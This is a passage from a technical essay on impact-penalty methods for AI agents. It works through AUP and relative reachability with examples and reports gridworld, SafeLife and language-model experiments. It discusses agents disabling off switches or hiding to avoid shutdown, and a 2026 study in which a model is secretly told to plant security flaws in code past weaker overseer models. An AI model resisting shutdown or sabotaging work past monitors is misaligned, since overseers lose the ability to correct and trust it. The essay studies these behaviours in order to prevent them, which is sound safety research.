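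Turner's essay includes a picture of four points in a row, A, B, C and D, with an agent at C that can move one point per turn. If it moves to B, it can no longer reach D within one turn. The example is small enough to calculate all three measures by hand. The calculations use a discount of 0.9, a baseline in which the agent is still at C, and one goal per point for attainable utility. The second column removes the action "right", so the agent can no longer return to C.

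| Measure | Can move left and right | Can move only left |
|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Relative reachability | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Attainable utility | 0.10 | 0.30 |

The agent makes the same move from C to B in both columns. Without "right", it can't return to C, which accounts for most of the increase in the penalty. Point D, however, no longer adds to the penalty, because the agent couldn't have reached it from C either.

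### Penalizing losses, gains or both

A designer can choose the function f separately from the rest of the formula. Setting f(d) = max(d, 0) penalizes only losses, f(d) = max(−d, 0) penalizes only gains, and f(d) = |d| penalizes any change. A designer could combine relative reachability with |d|, or attainable utility with max(d, 0).

Turner and colleagues argue for penalizing an agent when it becomes more capable, because it can do so by avoiding correction. Suppose a factory robot predicts that people will shut it down if it does nothing. It can achieve nothing after a shutdown, so hiding among the machines increases what it can achieve compared with the baseline of doing nothing. If the measure counted only losses, the robot could hide without penalty, and people could then no longer correct its reward.

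The TurnTrout essay gives figures for a case like this. A robot stands on a row of three squares and has three auxiliary goals, one for standing on each square. It believes a person will switch it off with probability 0.95. The expected attainable value of each goal is 0.05 if the robot waits, 1 if it disables its off switch, and 0 if it shuts itself down. Turner's penalty counts both increases and decreases in these values. The first two columns of the table apply the other choices of f to his figures.

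| Action | Losses only | Gains only | Any change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disable the off switch | 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Shut itself down | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |

When the penalty counts only losses, the robot is penalised for shutting itself down but not for disabling the switch, so the penalty favours disabling it. Krakovna and colleagues found the same behaviour in tests with the inaction baseline. Agents with a losses-only version of relative reachability or attainable utility disabled the switch, and agents with the absolute-value version left it alone. With the starting-state baseline, agents left it alone under every version, probably because disabling it is irreversible. The pattern also depends on how the environment represents an interruption. It did not hold in another test environment, where interrupting the agent leaves it stuck instead of ending the episode.

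Penalizing gains can keep the agent from making desirable changes. The measure also doesn't distinguish an off switch from an ordinary obstacle. If a faulty shutter were about to trap the robot in a corner, stepping out of the way would increase the robot's attainable values relative to the baseline, just as disabling the switch does.

A later, conceptual version on TurnTrout focuses on power, meaning the ability to achieve goals in general. It reduces the agent's reward in proportion to how much the agent's actions change its power. Turner summarizes the instruction as doing the task "but don't gain power". Penalizing only gains would match that summary, but the robot could then break the vase without penalty, because breaking it only removes options.

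In many simple worlds, gains do not occur. Suppose nothing changes while the agent waits, future rewards keep their full value and there is no deadline. If an action would help the agent bring something about, the agent could wait one step and take the action then. Waiting therefore leaves it at least as well placed as acting, so acting produces either a loss or no change relative to the baseline. Gains appear when the world changes without the agent acting, as with the person reaching for the off switch, or when delay reduces the value the agent can obtain. Suppose a robot is five steps from the roof of a house, and the first step is to fetch a ladder. With a discount of 0.9, fetching it increases the value of reaching the roof from 0.9⁵ to 0.9⁴, a gain of about 0.07. Without discounting, the gain is zero. How strongly the penalty discourages gathering tools and resources may therefore depend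 on the discount, which designers often choose for other reasons.

### Why more actions can raise or lower the penalty

Each of these measures contains a maximum over future behaviour, and the step-by-step formula for reachability shows how the action set enters it. For x ≠ y,

R(x; y) = γᵣ maxₐ Σ_z p(z | x, a) R(z; y)

Here p(z | x, a) is the probability that action a leads from x to z. The maximum runs over every action in the assumed action set, at this step and every later one. Turner's definition of attainable utility has the same structure, alternating between averaging over what the agent might observe and taking the best next action, up to a fixed horizon.

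Let A be an action set, and let B contain every action in A plus some extra ones. The actions in A have the same effects in both sets, and ∅ is the same action in both. Let Vᴬ(s) and Vᴮ(s) be the values of one auxiliary goal in state s under A and B. The agent can follow any policy from A when it has B, because it can ignore the extra actions. The best policy under B is therefore at least as good as the best one under A, so Vᴮ(s) ≥ Vᴬ(s) in every state.

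Let g(s) = Vᴮ(s) − Vᴬ(s) be the improvement that the extra actions bring in state s. It is never negative. The difference on which the penalty depends is now

Vᴮ(b) − Vᴮ(s′) = [Vᴬ(b) − Vᴬ(s′)] + [g(b) − g(s′)]

The second bracket can be positive or negative. If the extra actions help more from the baseline than from the actual state, a loss grows. If they help more from the actual state, the loss shrinks and may become a gain, which an absolute-value penalty also counts. The penalty can therefore rise or fall as the action set grows, even though the attainable values can't fall. For any of the three choices of f, the unweighted penalty for one goal changes by at most the size of the second bracket.

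Giving an agent another action can raise or lower the measured impact of what it does. Suppose a robot breaks a piano. The measured impact is larger if the robot can play the piano, because it has lost the chance to make music, and smaller if it can repair pianos.

The number of actions does not in itself affect the measured impact. Adding an action leaves every maximum unchanged if the action has exactly the same effects as an existing one or is not useful for any auxiliary goal.

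### The paint and the closet

Turner's main worked example in the TurnTrout essay has a robot next to a bucket of paint and a closet. The robot can take the null action, knock over the bucket ("paint"), which covers the neighbouring square with paint, or go through a one-way door into the closet ("enter"). The four auxiliary goals are paint on the square, no paint on the square, the robot inside the closet, and the robot outside it. Each goal has an attainable value of 1 if the robot can still achieve it within the next three steps, and 0 otherwise. The penalty is the average change in attainable value across the four goals.

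| Goal | After ∅ | After "paint" | After "enter" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paint on the square | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| No paint on the square | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Robot inside the closet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Robot outside the closet | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Penalty | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

The robot's task is to get paint on the square, which earns a reward of 1. Painting has a penalty of 1/4 because the robot can't clean the square afterwards. Entering the closet has a penalty of 1/2 because a robot shut inside can neither paint the square nor get out. Turner divides each penalty by 0.5, the assumed impact of a small reference action, so painting yields 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 and entering the closet yields −1. Doing nothing yields 0, so the robot paints the square and then takes the null action.

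The following invented variations keep Turner's room, four goals and penalty (before the division by 0.5) and change only the list of actions. "Exit" lets the robot open the closet door from inside, and "scrub" lets it remove the paint.

| Assumed action set | Penalty for painting | Penalty for entering |
|---|---|---|
| ∅, enter | not available | 1/4 |
| ∅, enter, paint | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| ∅, enter, paint, exit | 1/4 | 0 |
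| ∅, enter, paint, exit, scrub | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, the robot can't paint anywhere, so the only option it loses by entering the closet is being outside. Adding "paint" makes a painted square attainable from outside the closet but not from inside, and the penalty for entering doubles. Adding "exit" makes all four goals attainable from inside too, so the penalty falls to zero. The penalty for entering therefore rises and then falls as actions are added. Adding "scrub" likewise keeps all the goals attainable after painting, so the penalty for painting also falls to zero.

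Whether a door is one-way depends on the robot using it. A robot without hands can push the door open from outside but cannot turn the handle inside, while a robot with hands can do both. Adding "exit" to the available actions can therefore make the door work in both directions without changing the door or the room.

*Conservative Agency* divides the penalty by the total attainable value after the null action, but the scaled penalty still depends on the available actions. In the first three rows, the scaled penalty for entering is 1/3, 1/2 and 0.

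Once "scrub" is on the list, the robot can paint the square without penalty, because the measure depends on whether the robot could undo the change, not on whether it will. Discounting adds a small penalty for the time that undoing would take, which is one step here. If each step multiplies a goal's value by 0.9, the penalty for painting is 0.275 without "scrub" and 0.05 with it.

### If the null action is the only future action

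At one extreme, the calculation assumes that the agent can take only the null action after the action being evaluated. With no other actions to maximize over, the value of each goal is the score it will get if the agent does nothing more, and the penalty measures how much the evaluated action actually changes that score.

In the paint example, the penalty for painting is now 1/2. The value of the goal of having paint on the square goes from 0 to 1, the value of the opposite goal goes from 1 to 0, and the values of the two closet goals don't change. The penalty for entering the closet is also 1/2, because entering swaps the values of the two closet goals and doesn't affect the paint goals. Giving the robot the ability to exit or scrub changes neither penalty, because each is calculated as if the robot could not use that ability.

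This version is close to Armstrong and Levinstein's twenty billion questions, with auxiliary goals in place of their variables. It does not depend on the action set, but it misses changes in what the agent could do next. Suppose a robot copies the key to a laboratory and then stands still. Unless one of the goals concerns keys, this version measures no change, although the robot can now enter the laboratory at any time. A penalty that searches over future actions would detect the shorter route into the laboratory. The search makes the penalty depend on the assumed actions, but it also allows the penalty to detect a gain in power.

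### If the agent can do anything

At the other extreme, the agent can turn any state of the world into any other. Every goal is then as attainable after an action as before it, so without discounting, the penalty for any action is zero. The agent could kill everyone on Earth without penalty, because it could also bring them back.

With discounting, the penalty stays slightly above zero but no longer depends on how much the agent changes. If the agent can reach any state in one step, the reachability of the state it leaves falls from 1 to γᵣ, and the reachability of the state it enters rises from γᵣ to 1. All other states stay at γᵣ. Relative reachability is therefore (1 − γᵣ)/|S| for every change. In a world with a million states and γᵣ = 0.99, moving a cup and destroying a continent both receive a penalty of 0.00000001. Unreachability had the same fault in the Box environment, except that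 it gave every change the maximum penalty instead of one near zero.

This extreme case matters because of the Omni Test, a standard for AI safety that Yudkowsky proposes in *Omnipotence test for AI safety*. Under this standard, an advanced AI should stay aligned, avoid catastrophe or fail safely even if it suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome it chose. Yudkowsky does not expect this to happen, but he argues that a design's safety should not rest on a guess about which options the AI will lack, since nobody can be very confident about the limits of an advanced system. He compares a design that fails the test to rocket software that would make the engines explode if four planets lined up. NASA engineers would treat this as a serious bug even if the planets would not line up for a hundred years, because it would show that the program handles some general case wrongly.

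In the TurnTrout essay, Turner argues that AUP passes. His full proposal divides each penalty by the impact of a small reference action, such as making one paperclip. If the agent can undo everything, the reference impact is also zero. A special rule then gives every action except doing nothing (∅) a penalty of 1.01. Task utility can't exceed 1, so every other action scores lower than ∅, and the agent does nothing.

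Turner calls this result trivial and unrepresentative of how the agent would generally behave. It satisfies Yudkowsky's wording, which allows an AI to fail safely. Yudkowsky also recommends that an AI suspend itself when something very strange has happened to its abilities. But the agent stops because of the special rule, since the deviation measure gives every action a penalty of zero.

The rule applies only if the reference impact is exactly zero, and discounting alone can make it nonzero. Making the paperclip then has the same tiny impact as any other change, so every action has a penalty of exactly 1 after dividing by the reference impact. Turner lets the designer set a budget of N, which divides the penalty by N. With a budget of 2, rearranging the whole universe to complete the task would yield a net reward of 1 − 1/2 = 1/2, so the agent would do it.

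Turner also considers a less extreme case, where the agent gains a solar system's worth of computing material but not unlimited control. He expects the penalties to stay roughly the same, because the agent keeps recalculating the reference impact. It might make several times as many paperclips by using its budget more efficiently. His argument assumes that new abilities change the reference impact and all other impacts in proportion, and the paint example shows that they need not. "Scrub" reduces the penalty for painting to zero. If making a paperclip still uses a little energy that the robot can't recover, the reference impact stays above zero, so the special rule does not apply and the painting penalty divided by the reference impact is still zero. The problem can therefore arise whenever an agent can undo one particular kind of harm while other kinds remain permanent, even if it is not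 omnipotent.

### How the auxiliary goals interact with the actions

An auxiliary goal contributes to the penalty only if the agent's available actions make it more attainable from one of the two compared states than from the other. With only ∅ and "enter" available, the goal of having paint on the square contributed nothing, because the robot could not achieve it from any state. Adding "paint" made the goal contribute. So a set of goals that a designer has tested with one set of actions may produce different penalties when the agent gets new actions.

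Turner tries to avoid the choice of goals by including all of them. In the unbounded version of AUP, the auxiliary set contains every utility function that a computer could calculate, with values between 0 and 1. Each has the weight 2^(−ℓ(u)), where ℓ(u) is the length of a program for u, so simple goals count for more. For this set he states a theorem that he calls "no free attainable utility". Let u_A be the agent's task utility. If an action a changes how well the agent could do on its task, so that

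Q(u_A, a) ≠ Q(u_A, ∅)

then there is at least one other function u in the set for which Q(u, a) ≠ Q(u, ∅). Here Q(u, a) is the attainable value of u after action a.

Turner's proof starts with the case where the attainable task utility rises. The agent always controls its own actions, so the improvement must come from what it expects to observe. Some observation that u_A scores highly has become more likely, and any other function that also scores it highly becomes more attainable too. This step is loose, because the action may also raise the probability of observations that the other function scores badly. For a shorter proof, let u be half of u_A. Its attainable value is always half that of u_A, so it changes whenever u_A's does.

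The shorter proof also shows how little the theorem guarantees. The other goal may be just the task itself in smaller units, and the penalty, though not zero, may be small and unrelated to harm.

The theorem also does not apply to every action that matters. In Turner's example, painting does not change the attainable value of the painting task, which is 1 either way because a robot that waits can paint at the next step. The penalty of 1/4 comes from one of the other goals, and the theorem does not account for it. The theorem does not apply to an omnipotent agent either, because none of the agent's actions changes what it could attain.

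No real agent can use every computable function as an auxiliary goal, and the guarantee does not hold for a shorter list. Suppose the only auxiliary goals in the paint example are "no paint on the square" and "robot inside the closet". Entering the closet leaves both goals attainable and incurs no penalty, even though it makes the robot's own task impossible.

For near-term systems, Turner suggests goals related to the agent's surroundings, such as cleaning or stacking pallets for a robot on a factory floor. He conjectures that the robot would then move around fairly carefully. For more advanced agents, he expects randomly selected goals to be enough, because power helps with almost any goal, so a large change in power should show up in whichever goals the designer picks. Turner and colleagues give everyday examples of the same idea. Someone who goes hiking can't get to the airport as quickly,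 and someone reading a paper can't spend that time learning woodworking. The argument for AUP relies on many goals becoming easier or harder to achieve together in this way.

But whether an agent's abilities to achieve different goals rise and fall together depends on its available actions. In the paint example, entering the closet leaves the robot unable to paint or be outside, because the same door blocks both. If the robot can open the door from inside, entering affects neither ability. A random selection of goals may therefore work well for an agent with a few coarse actions and less well for one that can change things separately and reverse each change.

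The smallest sets that Turner considers have only one goal. One contains the agent's own task, so the agent tries to do its task without changing how well it could do it. The other contains a function that equals 1 while the agent is switched on. In the examples above, this second set gives the full 0.95 penalty for disabling the off switch, but no penalty for painting the square or entering the closet, since neither affects whether the robot stays on. It may therefore be useful against resistance to shutdown, but it doesn't penalize ordinary side effects.

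Changing the weights can change which action counts as worse. In Turner's room, the penalty for entering the closet is twice the penalty for painting. Suppose the designer lists the goal of having no paint on the square three times, making six goals in total. The penalty is then 3/6 for painting and 2/6 for entering, so painting counts as worse, although the room and the actions are the same. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving each state a weight in relative reachability, since people care much more about being able to reach some states than others. They propose learning these weights from human feedback.

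Turner presents AUP as value-agnostic, meaning that nobody has to tell the agent what people care about. In an interview with Krakovna on the podcast AXRP (2021), host Daniel Filan pointed out that an ordinary action may change the weather a year later, which probably should not count as a side effect, while deliberately steering a hurricane into an important city should. He asked whether a measure could distinguish these cases without referring to what people want. Krakovna answered that an impact measure probably can't be both value-agnostic and useful in the intended way.

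## What experiments with learned penalties have found

The paint example has so few states and actions that a reader can work out every penalty by hand. In most experiments, the agent has to estimate the attainable values from its own experience, so the penalty depends on which actions it has tried as well as which are available to it.

### How an agent learns its penalty

In *Conservative Agency*, Turner and colleagues give the agent a table with a Q-value for every goal, state and action. Suppose the agent takes action a in state s and arrives in s′. For each auxiliary goal i, it computes a target from the goal's reward for that step and the best value that the table now holds for the new state:

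Q′ = Rᵢ(s, a) + γ maxₐ′ Qᵢ(s′, a′)

It then moves its old estimate towards the target:

Qᵢ(s, a) ← Qᵢ(s, a) + α · (Q′ − Qᵢ(s, a))

The learning rate α lies between 0 and 1, and when α = 1 the target replaces the old estimate. The agent updates the values for its own task in the same way, using the task reward minus the penalty as the reward. It calculates that penalty from the auxiliary values it has learned so far.

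Suppose an auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for reaching a charging dock, which ends the episode. The table starts at zero, α is 1 and γ is 0.9. A robot one square from the dock moves right and reaches it, so the value of "right" in that square becomes 1. If the robot has never waited there, the null action still has a value of 0, so the penalty for moving right is 1. Once it has waited there, the null action's value is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and the penalty drops to 0.1. The penalty can also be too low. If the robot has never found the dock, all the values are zero, so it could wall off the dock without penalty.

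In a learned penalty, the assumed action set is in effect the set of actions the agent has tried in each state. In the paint example, a robot that can scrub the floor but never has would receive the same penalty for painting as a robot that can't scrub. The penalty would fall after the robot first scrubbed the floor successfully, although neither the room nor the robot's abilities had changed.

Turner and colleagues prove that the values and the penalty converge with probability 1 if there are finitely many states and actions, the agent never stops exploring, and the learning rate shrinks on a suitable schedule. Their experiments stopped after 6,000 episodes of at most 20 steps each. The agent acted at random in the first 4,000 episodes and took a random action a fifth of the time in the remaining 2,000.

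Krakovna and colleagues estimated reachability from a record of the agent's moves. The method initially treats every state as unreachable from every other. When the agent first moves from state x to state y, the method records that the agent can get from any state that leads to x to any state reachable from y. This works only if each action always has the same result in a given state.

The agent may also have to learn what the null action does. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) estimated this from the agent's experience of waiting, and assumed that waiting changed nothing in states where it had not yet waited. On a conveyor belt, the estimated inaction baseline therefore stays fixed at first, like the starting-state baseline. In their small environments, results were similar to those with an exact model.

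The scaling term, which is either the total attainable value after the null action or the penalty of a mild reference action, also depends on how the designer writes the auxiliary rewards. Multiplying all the auxiliary rewards by 10 leaves the scaled penalty unchanged with either term. But if the task never ends, adding 0.1 to every reward raises each Q-value by 0.1/(1 − γ), which is 25 when γ = 0.996. The differences between Q-values stay the same while the total of the Q-values grows, so dividing by the total makes the penalty smaller. Dividing by the penalty of a reference action avoids this.

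### Why one-step comparisons miss delayed effects

The basic AUP penalty can be far too small even when the values are learned perfectly. It compares Q(s, a) with Q(s, ∅), and both values assume that the agent acts optimally for the auxiliary goal from the next step on. The penalty therefore compares the agent with one that waits one step and then pursues that goal.

Turner and colleagues describe an agent that will be shut down unless it disables its off switch within two steps. The only auxiliary goal rewards it for staying on. They put the value of disabling the switch immediately at 1/(1 − γ) and the value of waiting at γ/(1 − γ), since an agent that waits can still disable the switch at the next step. With γ = 0.996, these values are 250 and 249, so the penalty is 1. If disabling the switch were instead compared with being shut down, the penalty would be 250.

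A planning agent can make that comparison with inaction rollouts. It simulates disabling the switch and then taking only null actions, which leaves the agent on, and compares this with taking null actions throughout, which leaves the agent off. The rollout gives the right answer because the agent cannot choose "disable" during the null steps. But this method needs a model of the world, which the one-step version does not need.

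### Comparisons in gridworlds

Krakovna and colleagues tested their three baselines with unreachability, relative reachability and attainable utility. They also varied the discounting and whether the penalty counted only losses or any change. The agent could move around a small grid or take the null action. The set of moves and the choice of null action stayed the same throughout. Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes, and the results are averages over 20 runs. A score of 1 means the desired behaviour and 0 the unsafe behaviour. The table shows some of the results with discounting, where "high" means close to the best possible score.

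| Penalty and baseline | Sushi | Vase | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.8 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Relative reachability, starting state | 0 | high | high |
| Relative reachability, inaction | high | 0 | high |
| Relative reachability, stepwise inaction | high | high | high |
| Unreachability, stepwise inaction | high | high | 0 |

An agent with no penalty already does well in the Sushi and Vase environments, so they test whether a penalty creates a new problem. Only Box tests whether a penalty prevents a side effect that would otherwise occur. Attainable utility with the stepwise baseline did well in all three environments, as did undiscounted relative reachability with the inaction baseline when it counted only losses.

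For each penalty in each environment, the researchers tried eight weights from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that scored best on the designer's true preferences, which the agent could not observe. The scores therefore measure how well each penalty works with a good weight, but do not show how to find that weight when the true preferences are unknown.

In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli tested agents in five gridworlds. The agent had the same five actions in every test: moving up, down, left or right, and the null action. It could push a crate into a corner in Options, bump into a person in Damage, and disable an off switch in Correction. Offset had a vase on a belt, and in Interference the agent could block a pallet moving towards a person. The agent earned 1 for completing its task. If it caused the side effect, the researchers subtracted 2 from its performance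 score, a deduction the agent did not observe.

The auxiliary goals were 30 reward functions chosen at random, and the penalty weight was 0.67. All the agents in the table except the ordinary learner and one-step AUP planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model. "Pass" means the agent achieved the best possible outcome.

| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
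| Ordinary learner, no penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP with planning | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| One-step AUP | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| AUP, losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |

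The relative reachability agent used the inaction baseline and counted only losses, and each of these choices also made AUP fail one of the same tests. Turner and colleagues therefore expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it used the stepwise baseline and penalized any change. The table supports both modifications, but it does not show that tracking goals works better than tracking states.

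The AUP agent with the starting-state baseline disabled the off switch, but Krakovna and colleagues' agents with that baseline did not. The penalty weight may explain the difference. Turner's agent left the switch alone only when the weight was above 1, and Krakovna and colleagues chose the best weight from a range up to 300.

Turner and colleagues also varied the settings of one-step AUP. Five random goals were enough for good behaviour in Options. The discount factor worked best at about 0.996. A much lower discount factor made each goal's value depend heavily on the agent's immediate surroundings, so ordinary movement incurred a large penalty, while one closer to 1 made the auxiliary values slower to learn.

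In the 2020 paper on future tasks, Krakovna and colleagues chose the weight without using the hidden preferences, taking the largest one at which the agent could still complete its task. The agent again had four moves and a null action. Without a reward for future tasks, it caused one side effect per episode in Box and two in a Sokoban puzzle with two boxes. Rewarding it for staying able to return to the starting state changed neither figure, because both tasks require irreversible moves. With the future-task reward and an inaction baseline, both figures fell to zero. Without that baseline, the agent also took the sushi off the belt.

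These figures come from a version that calculated the value of every future task exactly, which ran out of memory on a puzzle with three boxes. A neural network that estimated the values could handle that puzzle and reduced side effects there from 3 per episode to about 1.04. In Box, the network still caused 0.22 side effects per episode, while the exact version caused none.

### SafeLife

Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) wrote in *SafeLife 1.0* that relative reachability and AUP needed further research before anyone could apply them to large, changing worlds. They based SafeLife on the Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies according to how many of its neighbours are alive. SafeLife's agent can move in four directions, create or destroy living cells next to it, or do nothing.

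In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner and colleagues tested AUP on four SafeLife tasks. The three "append" tasks reward the agent for placing grey cells in marked areas, and the "prune" task rewards it for removing red cells. Green cells do not affect the reward, so the researchers measured side effects by the damage to them. The side-effect score is the Wasserstein distance between the green cells at the end of an episode and the green cells as they would have been if the world had evolved naturally. This distance is roughly the least total movement needed to turn one pattern into the other. Disturbing one green pattern typically adds 4 to the score.

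SafeLife has billions of states, so a table of Q-values is impractical. The agent first took random actions for 100,000 steps to collect images of the game. The researchers used these images to train an autoencoder, a neural network that compressed each image to a single number and then tried to reconstruct the image from it. That number became the reward for the only auxiliary goal. A second network learned the Q-values for that goal over the next million steps and then stayed fixed. Over the last 3.9 million steps, the agent trained on its task with the penalty, whose weight rose from 0.001 to 0.1. The penalty was a one-step comparison without the scaling term.

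The table compares AUP with an agent trained by the same method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), but without a penalty.

| Task | Side effects, as a share of PPO's | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Append, easy | 28% | higher than PPO's |
| Prune | about 75% | about the same |
| Append, more green cells | 63% | lower than PPO's |
| Append, new cells appearing at random | 39% | 111% of PPO's |

The researchers also tried a simpler penalty on the number of cells that differed from the start. It does not depend on what the agent could do next, so calculating it does not involve the action set. It caused fewer side effects than AUP in the prune task and the append task with more green cells, but earned less reward. AUP's advantage was clearest where the world changed without the agent. When new cells appeared at random, the agent with the simpler penalty wandered around and usually earned nothing.

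These results varied a lot with the levels used for training. On the easy append task, AUP's side effects were 28% of PPO's in the main comparison but just over half of PPO's in a later sweep with the same default settings. Turner and colleagues note that performance seemed sensitive to which levels the game generated. The main comparison also tested agents on the levels they had trained on, but the sweep included runs with a new level in every episode. In those runs, AUP still caused fewer side effects than PPO at every setting tested.

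Adding auxiliary goals had reduced side effects in the gridworlds, but in SafeLife, agents with four or eight goals did worse than agents with one. The researchers were surprised and could not explain why more goals made the results worse. They suspected that one goal was enough because destroying patterns makes many different goals harder to achieve. In a separate test, they replaced the autoencoder's output with a random combination of the pixels, which nearly halved side effects in the task with random new cells but helped little in the other three.

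Increasing the penalty's final weight from 0.1 to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at higher weights it stopped moving. Taking the null action in this game also differs from being absent, because cells next to the agent can't come to life or die. An agent standing beside a changing pattern therefore alters it, but receives no penalty for standing there.

### The action set in these tests

In these experiments, researchers compared baselines, measures, weights and numbers of goals, but every agent in a given environment had the same actions and the same null action. SafeLife has a larger action set than the gridworlds, but its world is also different, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of the actions.

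A simple test would be to add a "pull" action to the Box environment. The walls, the box and the goal would stay where they are, but the agent could pull the box out of the corner. Relative reachability should then give a smaller penalty for pushing the box into it, and the agent might take the short route again.

A result in the SafeLife paper indicates how large such an effect could be. Suppose the agent can always get from one state to another in k₁ steps and back in k₂ steps. For any goal with rewards between 0 and 1, the optimal values of the two states then differ by at most

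(1 − γᵐ) / (1 − γ), where m is the larger of k₁ and k₂

With the paper's discount factor of 0.97, the limit is about 8.8 if the return takes ten steps and 1 if each direction takes one step. A new action that shortens the return from ten steps to one therefore lowers the limit by almost nine-tenths. The actual penalty may already have been well below the limit, so an experiment is still needed to measure how much the penalty changes.

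### A penalty weight that adjusts itself

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapted AUP for agents built on language models, whose attainable values are hard to calculate. At each step, their method considers a list of candidate actions, which either the agent proposes or the environment supplies. One of them is a baseline action a₀, such as doing nothing or deferring to a person. Several overseers, which may be weaker models, give each candidate a score. The penalty is

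Δ(s, a) = Σᵢ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|

where qᵢ is the score from overseer i. The method picks the candidate with the highest U(s, a) − λΔ(s, a), where U is the agent's own score for the action. This resembles AUP with overseer scores in place of Q-values. But AUP's Q-values include a search over future actions, and an overseer's score need not. The penalty therefore detects a gain in power only if some overseer's score reflects it.

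The weight λ changes after every step. The designer sets a target α for the average loss, where the loss is a number between 0 and 1 for how bad the chosen action turned out to be. If the loss at step t is ℓₜ, the next weight is

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ℓₜ − α)

where η sets the size of the adjustments. (The paper uses α for the target, not for a learning rate.) With a target of 0.05 and η = 0.1, a violation with a loss of 1 raises the weight by 0.095, and a safe action lowers it by 0.005.

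Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss up to step t is at most

α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1) / (t + 1)

Here λ₀ is the starting weight and λ̄ is a weight at which the method always chooses the baseline action. The proof assumes that the baseline action never causes a loss, so once λ reaches λ̄, the loss is zero and the weight falls. The weight can never rise more than one adjustment above λ̄, which limits how far the total loss can exceed the target.

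The proof also requires finitely many states and actions, a starting weight no higher than λ̄ + η, and an exact measurement of the loss after each step. Every candidate other than the baseline must have a penalty above zero, because no weight would stop the agent from choosing a harmful action that the overseers scored exactly the same as the baseline. The states can arrive in any order, even one chosen by an adversary. A delay with a fixed maximum length in measuring the loss only slows convergence, but a consistent measurement error can shift the long-run average by as much as the error.

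The long-run target does not depend on the list of candidates, but the time needed to reach it does. The threshold λ̄ is the largest value, over all states and candidates, of

(U(s, a) − U(s, a₀)) / Δ(s, a)

or zero if that is larger. Suppose the only candidate besides the baseline scores 0.5 higher on U and has a penalty of 2, so λ̄ is 0.25. With λ₀ = 0 and η = 0.1, the limit on the average loss after 100 steps is the target plus 0.035. Now add a candidate that scores 0.4 higher than the baseline and has a penalty of only 0.1. The threshold rises to 4, and the limit becomes the target plus 0.41.

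The paper constructs a case in which this delay occurs. The agent has one tempting harmful action and keeps choosing it until the weight reaches the threshold. With a threshold of 4, a target of 0.05 and η = 0.1, it would choose that action 43 times in a row. The guarantee therefore covers the average of a measured loss, and Overman and Bayati say it is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes.

In their main test, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent wrote three patches for each of 300 real software bugs from the benchmark SWE-bench Lite, one each with a large, medium and small allowance of steps. Half the time, on average, the researchers secretly told the agent to hide a security flaw in the patch with the large allowance. Ten Claude Haiku 4.5 overseers scored each patch after seeing it and four random files from the project. The small-allowance patch was the baseline action.

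| Method | Patches with a hidden flaw | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline patch | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| Always the large-allowance patch | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method kept the rate of hidden flaws near or below the target, but gave up many bug fixes to do so. Always using the large-allowance patch fixed 17 percentage points more bugs than always using the baseline patch, and with a target of 5%, the method gained only 2.3 of those points. Matching the target doesn't show that the overseers are good at spotting flaws, because the weight keeps falling after safe choices until violations occur again.

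Overman and Bayati tested four rules for choosing the baseline action, and the rate of hidden flaws stayed between 9.8% and 11.1%, against a target of 10%. They did not vary the list of candidates on its own. An earlier version of the experiment had four candidates instead of three, but it also differed in the overseers, the scores and the share of sabotaged patches.

Another test of the method used MACHIAVELLI, a set of text games that involve ethical choices and usually offer about five actions at a time. In *Hero of Kendrickstone*, targets of 5%, 10% and 15% gave violation rates of 6.2%, 10.9% and 12.7%, compared with 21.5% when the agent ignored the overseers. With the 15% target, the agent earned about as much reward as without oversight. In *Pendragon Rising*, the 15% target reduced violations from 30% to 12%, but the reward fell from 435 to 343.

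In these games, the loss depends on the available actions because it counts how many more ethical violations an action involves than the least harmful option. A lie that involves one violation has a loss of 1 if an honest option is available and 0 if every option involves at least one violation. Removing the honest option would therefore reduce the lie's loss to 0 and change the baseline action, which is the option with the fewest violations.

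A final gridworld test compared the method with AUP at a fixed weight. The agent crossed a grid inhabited by eight species, which were common in summer and rare in winter. It could move in four directions or stay put, which was the baseline action. At nearly equal violation rates of 22.9% and 22.5%, the agent earned a total reward of 70 with the adjustable weight and 62 with the fixed weight. In a sample winter run, however, it did more total harm with the adjustable weight (55 against 19) because it moved around more. The paper also counts staying in an occupied square as harm, so the baseline action was not always free of loss and the proof does not strictly apply to this test.

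## How finely actions are divided and how each one is checked

"Go to the shop and buy food" can be one action or several thousand, including closing each finger around a coin. A robot operates in continuous time, so someone has to choose how long each step lasts. This choice hardly arose in the gridworld experiments, because one action moved the agent one square. It matters for a robot in a real kitchen because AUP calculates a penalty for every action and adds the penalties together.

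### Why finer division raises the total

In his 2018 essay, Turner calculates the penalty for each action by comparing taking it and then doing nothing for the rest of the plan with doing nothing from that step on. In his example, the plan is to open a door, walk across the room and sit down. The penalty for opening the door compares doing nothing for three steps with opening the door and then doing nothing for two. The penalty for walking compares opening the door and then doing nothing for two steps with opening the door, walking and then doing nothing for one. The penalty for sitting down compares opening the door, walking and then doing nothing for one step with completing the plan.

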